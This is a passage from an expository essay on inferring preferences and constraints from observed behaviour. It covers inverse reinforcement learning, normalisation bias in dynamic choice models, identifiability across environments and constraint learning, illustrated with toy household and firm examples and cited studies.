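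Even this count assumes that the researcher already knows the discount factor. According to Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, most studies fix it between 0.9 and 0.99, while studies that estimate it often find lower values. Their analysis of farmers in Story County, Iowa, uses the weaker assumption that planting a crop pays more when its market is more profitable. For farmers who planted corn after corn about 40% of the time, this puts the discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848. A reasoned assumption can therefore replace an arbitrary number, though it may give only a range.

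### Setting a payoff to zero

Researchers usually supply the missing payoffs by setting the payoff of one option to zero in every state. This is harmless for a single choice with no later consequences, because choices reveal only differences in payoff. It seems like choosing where to put zero on a thermometer. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) notes that, without further restrictions, data cannot refute such a normalisation.

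When choices have later consequences, however, setting a payoff to zero is an assumption about the world. Suppose an economist studying the cow record sets the payoff of ending the year without a cow to zero. That payoff applies both to a household that had no cow and went without, and to one that slaughtered its cow, so the economist has assumed that beef is worth nothing. The economist will then conclude that the household is the indifferent one and forecast that the disease changes nothing.

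Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated firm that decides each year whether to be in a market. The firm pays a cost to enter and a fixed cost each year it stays, and it receives a scrap value when it leaves. Researchers rarely have data on these amounts, so they usually set either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero. The table shows the true costs, the estimates under each assumption, and the probability that a firm outside the market enters when demand is low.

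| | Truth | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Enters, before any change | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Enters, with a subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Enters, with entry cost cut by 10% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Enters, with new pattern of demand | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |

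The second column of numbers comes from the same operation as the cow table. Taking 10 off the scrap value lowers the entry cost by 9.5, which is 10 times the discount factor of 0.95, and adds 0.5 to the cost of staying. All three sets of costs fit the old behaviour perfectly, even though one implies that the firm is paid to enter. Cutting that negative cost by 10% shrinks the payment, which amounts to a tax, so the forecast goes in the wrong direction.

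The table leaves out changes in what the firm's own actions lead to, the counterpart of the cattle disease. Victor Aguirregabiria and Junichi Suzuki tried such a change in a similar model in 2014, and Kalouptsidi and colleagues report that those predictions also went in the wrong direction. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) lists bias from such normalisations among the problems shared by all models of forward-looking people or firms.

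### Which predictions survive

Some rows of the table have the same entry in every column, so a researcher can sometimes make a correct prediction without knowing the true payoffs. Kalouptsidi and colleagues worked out when this is possible. The researcher can make the prediction if every set of payoffs that fits the old behaviour leads to the same new behaviour.

Adding a known amount to a payoff passes this test. A bounty of 2 for each calf would affect all three cow households equally, just as the subsidy of 0.9 affects the firm equally under all three sets of costs. A percentage change generally fails, because the researcher has to know the amount in advance and 10% of an unknown payoff is an unknown amount. Rust's study of when a bus company replaces its engines included a forecast of how often it would do so at different replacement costs. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that if those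 costs rise by a percentage, as they might when wages go up, the record does not determine how often the company would replace its engines.

Removing an option also passes, provided that the remaining options have the same consequences as before. If a law banned slaughter, all three households would rear a calf in about one in six of the years when they had no cow, because a household that owned a cow would have no choices left. Adding an option passes only if its payoff and its consequences are both suitable combinations of those of the existing options, which is a demanding condition for a new technology.

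Predictions generally fail when the transition dynamics change, with one important exception. The table shows an example of this exception, in which demand becomes equally likely to be high, medium or low each year, whatever it was the year before. Demand is exogenous, meaning the firm's actions can't affect it, and the researcher knows from price data how much the firm earns at each level of demand. Entering, staying and leaving still have the same effects on the firm's situation. The exception also relies on the assumption that the unknown costs depend only on which of these actions the firm takes, and not on demand. So a researcher may be able to forecast how farmers would respond to more volatile crop prices, but not how they would respond to a seed that changes what planting does to the soil.

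Predicting how much better off people will be is harder than predicting what they will do. If every payoff doubled, for example, the old record would be enough to predict people's new behaviour, but not how much better off they would be.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also tested a normalisation against real data on American farmland from 2008 to 2013. An earlier study by Paul Scott had set the fixed part of the payoff from leaving land out of crops to zero. The new study used the sale prices of farmland to measure its value to the owner, which supplied the value function *v* that behaviour alone leaves open. It rejected the zeros and estimated that taking land out of crops the year after a harvest had a fixed cost of about $2,380 an acre. The two versions of the model predicted exactly the same long-run response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns. But they predicted different responses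 to a fertiliser tax that made replanting more expensive, some of them in opposite directions. The check assumes that a field sells for what it is worth to its owner, but it at least uses evidence beyond the planting decisions.

*When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) recommends predicting observable quantities such as choice probabilities and market shares, which it describes as automatically free of the normalisation. This advice is sound when the normalisation only changes the units, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. It is not enough when the researcher sets a payoff to zero in every state of a dynamic model. The chance that a firm enters a market is also observable, yet the forecasts of it in the table ranged from 72.5% to 99.8%.

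When the data do not determine a single prediction, a researcher can still report a range. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, compute the highest and lowest outcomes consistent with the data and with mild assumptions about payoffs, and apply the method to firms' export decisions. For the cow household, the record alone is consistent with any rate of rearing after the disease arrives, from almost never to almost always. If the observer assumes that the household does not dislike slaughtering a cow, v(cow) is zero or more and the rate is at most 50%. If the observer also has reason to think that the beef is worth no more than 10, the rate is between 1% and 50%.

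## How different must the observed circumstances be to reveal what people wanted?

One more observation is enough to determine *u* and *t* in the salted-meat example. In 1850 the log-odds of salting were 0.8*u* + *t* = 4, which many pairs of values satisfy. With a refrigerator that keeps salted and plain meat equally well, the log-odds are *t* alone. If the household still salts its meat 73% of the time, then *t* = 1, so 0.8*u* = 3 and *u* = 3.75. This household salted its meat mostly to preserve it, but it also likes the taste a little.

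A refrigerator is a large change. Suppose instead that the household moves its meat to a slightly cooler cellar, where plain meat stays edible with probability 0.11 instead of 0.1. The log-odds become 0.79*u* + *t*, and the household salts 98.13% of the time instead of 98.20%. In principle, *u* and *t* can also be calculated from these two rates. But an observer who missed the difference, and recorded 98.20% in both cellars, would wrongly conclude that *u* = 0 and *t* = 4, meaning that the household cared only about the taste. Telling the two rates apart with reasonable confidence would take more than 300,000 records from each cellar.

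A third set of circumstances would test the answer. In a cold cellar where plain meat keeps half the time, *u* = 3.75 and *t* = 1 predict that the household would salt its meat 92% of the time. If it salted only 60% of the time, at least one assumption would be wrong. The observer might have the wrong behavioural model or the wrong probabilities, or might have left out something the household cared about, or the household's wants might have changed between one cellar and the next.

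### When two records are enough

The salted-meat example has only two unknown values. In general, behaviour in one environment leaves one free number for each state, the value *v*(*s*) of being in that state. Now suppose that two demonstrators share a reward function but live under different transition dynamics. The reward that an observer computes from the first record must equal the reward computed from the second, for every state and action:

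λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′|s,a) v₁(s′) = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′|s,a) v₂(s′)

The observer knows the policies, the transition dynamics and the discount factors, so only v₁ and v₂ are unknown. With *n* states and *k* actions, there are *nk* equations in 2*n* unknowns. Some equations may follow from the others, and the rank of the system is the number of independent equations.

Cao and colleagues showed that two demonstrators can be enough, but their condition was hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned that condition into a test of a matrix's rank. The two records determine the reward function, up to a constant, if and only if the rank is 2*n* − 1. The rank can never reach 2*n*, because no behaviour can reveal that constant. If the rank is below 2*n* − 1,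 some reward function that differs from the true one by more than a constant also fits the behaviour in both environments.

The household with the cow passes this test. It has two states, so the required rank is 3. Before the cattle disease, it made each choice half the time, which fitted any value of *v*(cow). When the disease kills half of calves and cows, the log-odds of rearing a calf become −0.45 × *v*(cow). If an observer sees the household rear a calf 1% of the time, the log-odds are about −4.5 and *v*(cow) is about 10, so this is the household that likes beef. There are four equations, one more than needed, so some behaviour would fit no reward function. For example, the log-odds of keeping a cow instead of slaughtering it are also −0.45 × *v*(cow), so no reward function would fit a household that reared calves 1% of the time but kept its cow 50% of the time.

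Rolland and colleagues show that observing two demonstrators in the same environment can also be enough to reveal what they wanted, if they discount the future differently. In the cow example, a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.9 makes the log-odds of rearing −0.1 × *v*(cow), so a rate of 27% again gives a value of 10.

The rank depends on the transition dynamics and discount factors but not on anyone's behaviour, so before collecting any behavioural data, a researcher can check whether two sets of circumstances could reveal what people wanted. But the researcher must know the transition dynamics very precisely, because a tiny error in one probability can change the rank. Rolland and colleagues deal with this by measuring how far the system is from failing the test and requiring that margin to be large compared with the error in the estimated probabilities.

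They also generated 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, and every one reached the required rank of 35. Two environments drawn at random are apparently almost always different enough to reveal what people wanted. Real environments are not random, though, and many contain something that prevents a full answer.

### Conditions nobody could change

A farming household cannot affect the weather, so the weather is an exogenous variable. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes such a variable, no number of demonstrators can determine the reward function, even up to a constant. This holds even if droughts are common where one demonstrator lives and rare where another lives.

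Suppose every reward in a dry year is 5 lower, whatever the household does. The household cannot change how many dry years there will be, so every policy it could follow loses the same amount on average. It therefore makes the same choices as a household that does not mind dry years. Its records can show how a drought changes the relative worth of sowing barley or selling a cow, but not how much the household minds the drought itself.

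This gap matters only once people can control droughts. Someone deciding how much to spend on a reservoir that would end them needs to know its benefit, which depends on exactly the number that the old choices did not reveal. Technology often lets people control conditions that they previously could not, so old records may often be inadequate in this way. An observer could learn more from the records if some households had been able to move to a wetter valley, because the weather they lived with would then have depended partly on their own choices.

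### Acting well without knowing the whole reward

A learner may not need the whole reward function to act well in a particular new environment. Rolland and colleagues also give an exact condition for this. A third environment adds *n* unknown values. If its equations raise the rank by exactly *n*, they only determine those new values, so watching a demonstrator there would reveal nothing more about the reward. Any reward function that fits the first two records then leads to the best behaviour in the third environment. If the rank rises by more than *n*, some reward function fits both records but leads to worse behaviour in the third.

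Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid where a wind pushes the agent one extra step. Each of the 400 states combines a position with a wind direction, and the agent's actions don't affect the wind. Observing demonstrators under different patterns of wind reduced the ambiguity until the fourth demonstrator, but not after that. Four demonstrators were enough to work out how to act optimally under *any* pattern of wind, although no number could have shown whether they liked a north wind for its own sake. Rolland and colleagues suspect that the number needed depends on how many directions the wind can blow in.

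Their other test used a standard model of a firm that decides each year how much to invest. The firm's productivity varies for reasons outside its control. With 20 levels of capital and 20 of productivity, there are 400 states, so the required rank is 799. Two firms whose productivity varied by different amounts gave a rank of only 552. This left the reward function very uncertain, but the two firms still met the condition for predicting a third whose productivity was at least 15 times as volatile.

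Kalouptsidi and colleagues could predict a firm's response to a new pattern of demand from one record, because they assumed the firm's unknown costs did not depend on demand. Rolland and colleagues allow the reward to depend on the wind or on productivity in any way, so they need more demonstrators. Both results cover changes in how an exogenous variable behaves, but not a change like the reservoir, which affects what people can do about that variable.

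### Circumstances that differ too little

Passing the rank test guarantees a correct answer only if the observer knows each demonstrator's policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example that passes the test even though the exact opposite of the true reward nearly fits both demonstrators' policies.

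Their example has two numbered states, which could stand for living in the country and living in town. The demonstrator, here a household, gets a reward of 1 for each year in town and 0 for each year in the country. Under the first set of circumstances, the household has a 0.75 probability of being in the country next year, whatever it does. Under the second set, the probability is 0.25, except that one of the two actions available in the country raises that probability by a small amount *β*.

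In the first environment choices have no consequences, so a household that loves the town and one that hates it both choose at random. The change from 0.75 to 0.25 moves most households from the country to the town, but it affects every action equally, so it reveals nothing about what they want. Only *β* provides any evidence. If *β* is 0.01, a household that loves the town takes the action that favours the country 49.8% of the time, and one that hates the town does so 50.2% of the time. Any *β* above zero satisfies the rank test, but telling those two rates apart takes about 50,000 choices. With fewer, a learner could easily get the sign of the reward wrong.

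Now suppose that a household in the country can choose between staying for another year and moving to town for good. One that loves the town moves in 79% of years, whereas a learner acting on the reversed reward moves in only 4%. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour calculate an average loss of 4.81, when a year in town is worth 1. (The formula printed in the paper gives the choice to households in town instead, but the loss of 4.81 matches the version described here.)

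They propose measuring the difference between environments by angles instead of a yes-or-no test. In the salted-meat example, each record gives a line on a graph of *u* against *t*, and the true values lie where the lines cross. The refrigerator line crosses the 1850 line at 39 degrees, while the line for the slightly cooler cellar crosses it at about a third of a degree. Sampling error turns each line into a band. Two bands that cross at a wide angle overlap in a small patch, but two that are nearly parallel overlap in a long sliver, and values at opposite ends of the sliver can be very different.

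With more unknowns, the lines become flat surfaces in many dimensions, and *principal angles* describe the tilt between them. The smallest principal angle is always zero, because both surfaces contain the direction in which every reward rises by the same constant. The second one, *θ*, is above zero exactly when the environments pass the rank test. In the town example, *θ* is small when *β* is small.

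Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a wide angle *θ* limits the loss caused by imperfect data. If both demonstrators fall short of the best behaviour by at most *ε*, as judged by the inferred reward, then the loss from acting on that reward in any new environment is at most *ε* divided by sin²(*θ*/2) and by a constant that depends on the problem. Narrowing the angle from 60 degrees to 6 makes this limit about 90 times larger.

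The theorem is much less useful as a guide to how much data to collect. The limit includes a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, when the discount factor is 0.9 and rewards are no larger than the weight on the bonus for randomness. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the limit is loose and describes the worst case, but their experiments support the role of the angle. They recorded two demonstrators on a grid, one in a north wind and one in an east wind, and tested the inferred reward in a south wind and with the controls rearranged. A stronger wind widened the angle between the demonstrators' environments, and the reward transferred better.

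Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward inferred from a single demonstrator in one environment will do reasonably well in another that is similar enough. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's proof that even a tiny change can make a fitted reward as wrong as possible, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit how large rewards can be. For example, a disease that kills 1% of cattle changes the log-odds of rearing a calf by −0.009 × *v*(cow). If *v*(cow) could be 500, the household might almost stop rearing calves. If it must lie between −10 and 10, the household will still rear a calf between 48% and 52% of the time, and any guess within that range will lose it very little reward.

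### Choosing what to observe

An observer who can arrange the circumstances can make them differ in the most useful way. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) illustrates this with an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. The agent may also like another square, *y*, and pass through it whenever that adds no steps. The observer can find out by moving the walls, but not by watching the agent for longer in the same maze. If the agent heads for *y* when *y* is four steps away and *x* is eleven, the observer learns that it likes *y* and roughly how much.

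Amin and Singh then imagine an experimenter who can set the transition dynamics, and a demonstrator whose reward depends only on the state. The experimenter first offers choices between pairs of states, eliminating half the candidates for the best state each time, and finds the worst state the same way. The experimenter then offers each remaining state against a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the demonstrator is indifferent. If the demonstrator finds a state exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best and a 70% chance of the worst, that state's reward is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. One experiment can test all the remaining states, so finding the rewards of 100 states to within 0.01 takes about 21 experiments.

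Nobody has that much control over people's lives, but a robotics laboratory can change the weight of an object or the friction of a table. Villin and colleagues assume a fixed list of available environments and ask which one to use next. Their method estimates how strongly behaviour in each environment would depend on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, and picks the most informative environment.

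In a test on 100 mazes with the same three goals, the learner had to infer the goals' values. The version of the method that chose its own mazes from the start learned as good a reward from 20 demonstrations as a learner going through the mazes in turn did from 100. The version with a theoretical guarantee first visits the mazes in turn to get a rough estimate, and it took about 60 demonstrations to catch up. The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator who cannot reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that the other squares are all equally attractive.

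Villin and colleagues also compared methods on randomly generated problems with 20 states. Each learner received 100 demonstrations, either all from one environment or drawn from ten. In one version of the test, the ten environments all differed from one another about equally, and in the other, some were close to each other and some were not. The table shows the largest loss in 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100.

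| Method | Evenly varied environments | Unevenly varied environments |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, environments chosen from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Copying made robust to varied environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

IRL did slightly worse than behavioural cloning when the learner had seen only one environment, so the usual argument for IRL, that a reward can transfer where a copied policy cannot, did not hold in that case. A plausible reason is that a learner with a wrong reward will actively pursue the wrong outcome in a new environment, while a clone keeps doing what worked in the old one.

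In the evenly varied test, most of the improvement came from varying the environments. Even a method that learned a single policy to copy did far better than IRL from one environment. In the unevenly varied test, visiting all ten environments in turn reduced the loss only to 19.59, barely below the clone's. Many of those visits gave the learner no new information, and choosing which environments to visit cut the loss by about a third.

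Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, also found that the choice of environments matters more than their number. They prove that one environment can leave the reward ambiguous even if a person gives unlimited feedback there, including comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. In their experiments, a teacher picked both the environments and the feedback. When the feedback was demonstrations, the teacher needed an average of 4.3 environments in one simulated task and 5.5 in another, and the learner then made almost no mistakes in environments it had never seen. The same amount of feedback chosen at random covered more environments (5.2 and 7.1) but gave worse results. Because the teacher already knew the true reward, the experiments show how few environments can be enough, but not how someone still trying to discover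 the reward would find them.

More efficient statistical methods cannot replace this variety in the observed circumstances. Hao and colleagues remove the ambiguity by assuming a value for the average reward in each state under some chosen way of behaving. They then estimate the reward from the old environment and work out what to do in the new one jointly, rather than one after the other as is usual, so that small errors in the estimated reward have much less effect on the resulting behaviour. This helps when data are scarce, but with unlimited data both procedures arrive at the same reward, which is wrong if the initial assumption is wrong.

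### Restricting what people could have wanted

One can also consider fewer reward functions instead of observing more circumstances. Viano and colleagues adopted the common restriction that rewards depend only on the state. Rolland and colleagues note that a single demonstrator may then be enough if the available actions lead to sufficiently different states. Under this restriction, the original cow record has only one explanation. Rearing a calf and going without must have the same immediate reward, because both begin in a year without a cow. The household chose each option half the time, so it must have been indifferent to having a cow the following year.

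This answer is correct only if the household gets nothing from the actions themselves. If it likes beef, the restriction gives the wrong answer, and an observer couldn't detect the mistake from the record. The observer could treat "beef on the table" as a separate state, but that adds another unknown value, as "edible and salty" did in the salted-meat example.

Another restriction is that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. The salted-meat example assumed this, since the household cared only about edible meat and a salty taste, which is why two records were enough. Rolland and colleagues also applied the restriction to the investment model, assuming that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of its sales, its remaining capital and the amount it invested. Data from the same two firms, which had left the reward so uncertain before, were then enough to determine all three weights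 exactly. This worked even though productivity was exogenous, because no weighted sum of those three features rewards high productivity regardless of what the firm does.

The assumption is easier to defend for a firm, whose accounts list much of what it is trying to increase, than for a household. If households in 1850 also salted meat because guests expected it, leaving out hospitality would make *t* too high. With two records and two features, the equations would still have an exact solution. We would need a third record to detect the omission, and even then we could detect it only if hospitality mattered more in some of the circumstances than in others.

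### What history can supply

History contains many changes in circumstances that can stand in for experiments we cannot run, such as giving refrigerators to people in 1850. There were hard frosts, cattle diseases and new roads, and technology reached some places decades before others. Rolland and colleagues point out that their results apply even when only one person is observed, as long as the environment changes over time, the reward stays the same and the person adapts to each change.

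The most helpful changes, such as a frost, alter the consequences of some actions more than others. A famine that halved every household's food regardless of what the household did could be a far greater event yet reveal much less, like the move from 0.75 to 0.25 in the town example. Historical records contain many changes in weather and world prices. These can help an observer predict behaviour under other weather or prices, but they cannot show how much people minded the weather itself.

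Comparing places is riskier than following one household, because tastes may differ between places. Suppose households salt their meat 98% of the time in a warm region and 73% of the time in a cold region, where plain meat keeps just as well as salted meat. These rates fit two explanations. People in both regions may have the same tastes, with *u* = 3.75 and *t* = 1. Or perhaps nobody in either region cares about preservation, and people in the warm region like salt more, with *t* = 4 there and *t* = 1 in the cold region. Following one household through a frost removes this problem, although the frost may end before the household has changed its habits, and over longer periods its tastes may change too.

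Some of the necessary variation never occurred. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, so more demonstrations from those environments cannot reduce it. One such aspect is *h*, the value of avoiding the harm from salt, which could not affect any choice while nobody knew of the danger. Only records of choices made after people learned of the danger can help, and those come from later generations.

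A learner must still decide how to act when it cannot observe behaviour in further circumstances. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort the existing methods into three groups. Some pick any reward that fits the observed behaviour, though it may be wrong. Others choose the policy whose greatest possible loss is smallest, which can be too cautious. The rest minimise the average loss over all the rewards that fit. Lazzati and Metelli favour this last approach and show that a learner can follow it by optimising the average of those rewards.

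But an average requires weights and limits on how large the rewards can be. Lazzati and Metelli found that the obvious choice, equal weight for every reward between −1 and 1, makes some ways of behaving more likely than others before the learner has seen any data. Their own weights correct this but still need limits. For the household with the cow, weighting every *v*(cow) between −10 and 10 equally gives an average of 0, and the learner would go on rearing calves half the time after the disease arrived. With a range from 0 to 10, the average is 5, and the learner would rear them about 10% of the time. The household's record from before the disease fits both ranges equally well.

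## How can a rule or a shortage be told apart from a wish?

Old records usually show what people did, but they often leave out what the law forbade or what the shops had run out of. Suppose a household spends a weekly income of 12 on meat and bread, which both cost 1 per unit. Its reward function, which economists would call its utility, is

2 ln(meat) + ln(bread)

The logarithms mean that each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. A household with this kind of utility divides its spending in proportion to the two weights, so it buys 8 units of meat and 4 of bread. Then the government rations meat to 3 units a week. The household buys all 3 and spends the rest of its budget on 9 units of bread. An observer who doesn't know about the ration sees three times as much spending on bread as on meat and concludes that bread matters three times as much to this household, when it actually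 matters half as much.

### Why a limit looks like a distaste

A little more meat adds utility at a rate of 2 divided by the amount the household already has, which is 2/3 per unit at the ration. The bread the household would give up for it is worth 1/9 per unit. The difference, 5/9, is the *shadow price* of the ration, the rate at which the household's utility would rise if the government loosened the limit slightly. Since each unit of money spent on bread adds 1/9 to utility, the household would pay up to 5 per unit on top of the shop price for slightly more meat.

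A limit has a positive shadow price only where it binds. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses this condition to infer limits from behaviour. If a household wants only 8 units, a ration of 10 would have a shadow price of zero, and the household's purchases would not reveal the rule.

A second household has no ration but hates the smell of cooking meat, which lowers its utility by 5/9 per unit. At 3 units of meat, a little more would add 2/3 − 5/9 = 1/9 utility per unit, the same as more bread, so the household stops there. A third household simply prefers bread, with utility ln(meat) + 3 ln(bread), and it also buys 3 units of meat. The table shows how much meat each household would buy in other circumstances.

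| | Rationed | Hates the smell | Prefers bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 3 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.75 |
| Income of 12 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Income of 24 | 3 | 3.3 | 6 |
| Income of 12, no rationing | 8 | 3 | 3 |

An observer who sees only the second row cannot predict the last one, but changes in income would help. When the first household is poor, the ration does not bind, and its spending shows that meat matters twice as much to it as bread. When it is rich, it stops at exactly 3 units. If many households with different incomes all stopped at exactly 3 units, a ration would be a much better explanation than a shared taste.

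The shadow price also changes with income. It is zero at an income of 3, about 0.56 at 12 and about 0.62 at 24, while the second household's dislike of the smell stays at 0.56.

### What a choice can show

Revealed preference theory, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, tries to infer what people prefer from their choices alone. If someone chooses one option when another was available, economists using the theory infer that the person likes the first at least as much as the second. They infer nothing about options the person did not have. The rationed household's purchases therefore show that it prefers 3 units of meat and 9 of bread to, say, 2 and 10, but not how it ranks 8 and 4, which it could not buy.

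If the observer also has records from before rationing, the household will seem to contradict itself. It once chose 8 and 4 when it could afford 3 and 9, and it now chooses 3 and 9 when it can apparently afford 8 and 4. A hidden limit would explain this reversal just as well as a change of mind or irrationality, though the observer might settle on one of those instead. If the records began only after rationing, the observer would not see the reversal and so would not have this reason to suspect a limit.

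Options can be missing for less obvious reasons than a law. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping is all they notice, although a cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packets will infer that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

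Freedman and colleagues measured the harm from such mistakes in simulated grids, where a robot learned how much a person minded lava and long journeys. They calculated its loss relative to a robot that knew which routes the person could have chosen. When the person lacked the best route and the robot's only mistake was to assume too many options, the average loss was 0.23, where reaching the goal was worth 2. When the robot also left out routes the person did have, the average loss was 2.06. The median loss was zero in both cases, so a few large losses account for most of the difference.

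The meat ration shows how such a disaster can happen. If the observer believes that butchers sold meat only in lots of 3, 5 or 8 units, the household appears to have taken the smallest lot on offer, and the observer concludes that it wants as little meat as possible. Someone who knew that the household could have bought 1 or 2 units would not make this mistake. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, which is sensible if the observer has to guess. But the observer who had never heard of the ration assumed too many options, and still got the relative importance of meat and bread wrong by a factor of six.

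### Working out the limit

*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* is a way to infer the limits people acted under. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) assume that the observer already knows the demonstrator's reward function and the consequences of each action, and that every demonstration obeyed the limits. The reward function may come from an earlier period. In one experiment, they learned it from recordings of people walking across an empty space, then used later walks to detect a new obstacle. The household's reward function could similarly be learned from its purchases before rationing.

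As in the salted-meat example, the probability of each purchase is proportional to the exponential of its utility, and here that exponential is meat² × bread. Suppose the household buys whole units, and at least one of each. Buying 3 units of meat and 9 of bread then has a weight of 81, and buying 8 of meat and 4 of bread has a weight of 256. The eleven possible purchases have a total weight of 1,716, and the three that the ration allows have a total of 132. The household would therefore buy 3 units of meat or fewer in one week out of 13 on average without a ration, and every week with one. Each such week multiplies the odds in favour of a ration by 13, so ten of them multiply the odds by more than 100 billion.

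The method scores any proposed limit this way. A limit scores well if it forbids things the demonstrators would have found very tempting but never did. A ban on buying exactly 1 unit of meat would explain almost nothing, because the household would rarely have done that anyway. A ration of 5 units would multiply the odds by only 3.9 a week. A single purchase of 3 units would rule out a ration of 2.

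A single lapse can therefore mislead the method. If the household once bought 5 units on the black market, that week has zero probability under a ration of 3, so the strictest ration the method can infer is 5. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that the method can learn only limits that every demonstration respects.

An inferred rule can also forbid too much. If the record covers a few weeks in which the household always bought exactly 3 units, a rule that bans every other amount fits it best. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that forbidding everything absent from the recorded behaviour is always a trivial solution. Researchers avoid it by favouring the smallest set of limits that explains the behaviour.

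Zhang and colleagues look for small changes to what people did that would have made them better off. If the rationed household had exchanged one unit of bread for one of meat, its utility would have risen from 4.39 to 4.85. Their method learns from the demonstrations how actions change the situation, simulates small improvements of this kind, and treats them as evidence of what the demonstrators could not do. Nobody therefore has to break a dangerous rule to reveal it. The inference depends on the assumed reward function, however, because the household that prefers bread would have turned down the same exchange.

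Most of these methods take the reward function as given, because if both it and the limits are unknown, all three households in the table fit the same record. Even when the reward function is known, several different limits can fit the record. For example, the first household would also have bought 3 units of meat and 9 of bread under a law requiring every household to buy at least 9 units of bread. With an income of 24, it would buy 15 units of meat under that law, but 3 under the ration.

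### Using the limit somewhere new

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to simulated robots with too many possible situations to list. They trained a neural network to estimate whether each action is allowed in each situation. The learner practised the task within the limits estimated so far. The researchers then adjusted the network to rule out more of what the learner did but the demonstrator did not, and repeated both steps until the two behaved alike.

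In one test, a four-legged robot earned more reward the further it got from its starting point. Walking backwards was easier, but the researchers had forbidden it to enter a region behind it. Their method learned to avoid the region, and so did a comparison method based on imitation. The researchers then gave the limits inferred by each method to a different robot that had to move in a circle, and to a copy of the first robot with two disabled legs. Both robots did as well as a demonstrator when they used the new method's limits. With the comparison method's limits, they never entered the region but earned less than robots that ignored the limits, probably because those limits also ruled out many harmless actions.

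Anwar and colleagues still had to know the reward function. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, infer an overall reward and then split it into a sum of two parts. One is the task reward, which may depend only on features the researchers choose. The method looks for the task reward that comes closest to explaining the behaviour by itself and treats the remainder as a limit, set just loose enough to allow everything in the demonstrations.

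The method was tested on a simulated robot that had to carry an object on a tray without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. After 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, the robot carried objects of other shapes with a success rate of up to 89.1%. It outperformed the next best method, by Anwar and colleagues, by up to 72%.

The result depends on which features the researchers allow in the task reward. For the tray, they allowed only the positions of the tray and the goal, so any care about tilting had to end up in the remainder. For the household, if the task reward can put any weights on meat and bread, ln(meat) + 3 ln(bread) explains the purchases completely, and the ration is mistaken for a strong preference for bread. If the researcher fixes the weights at 2 and 1, the remainder is a penalty on meat, and the most meat in any demonstration gives the correct limit of 3, but knowing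 those weights means already knowing what the household wants.

An inferred limit can also depend on the circumstances in which the behaviour was observed. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that these methods may recover the situations from which failure is unavoidable, rather than the failure itself. A car travelling at 20 metres per second whose brakes slow it by 5 metres per second each second needs 40 metres to stop, so a careful driver at that speed stays at least 40 metres from a cliff edge. On an icy road the same car might need 100 metres, and a learner that kept to the 40-metre limit would go over the edge.

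### A ban or a penalty?

A binding limit looks like a dislike, but a learner that models it as a penalty added to the known reward function may break the limit in a new environment. Liu and colleagues' survey gives an example. A short path through a forbidden place is worth 10, and a longer path around it is worth 9. Demonstrators take the longer path, which a penalty of 1.1 on the forbidden place would explain. In a new environment, the longer path is worth only 8.8 and the short path is worth 8.9 after the penalty, so the learner walks through the forbidden place, whereas a learner that had inferred a ban would go around it.

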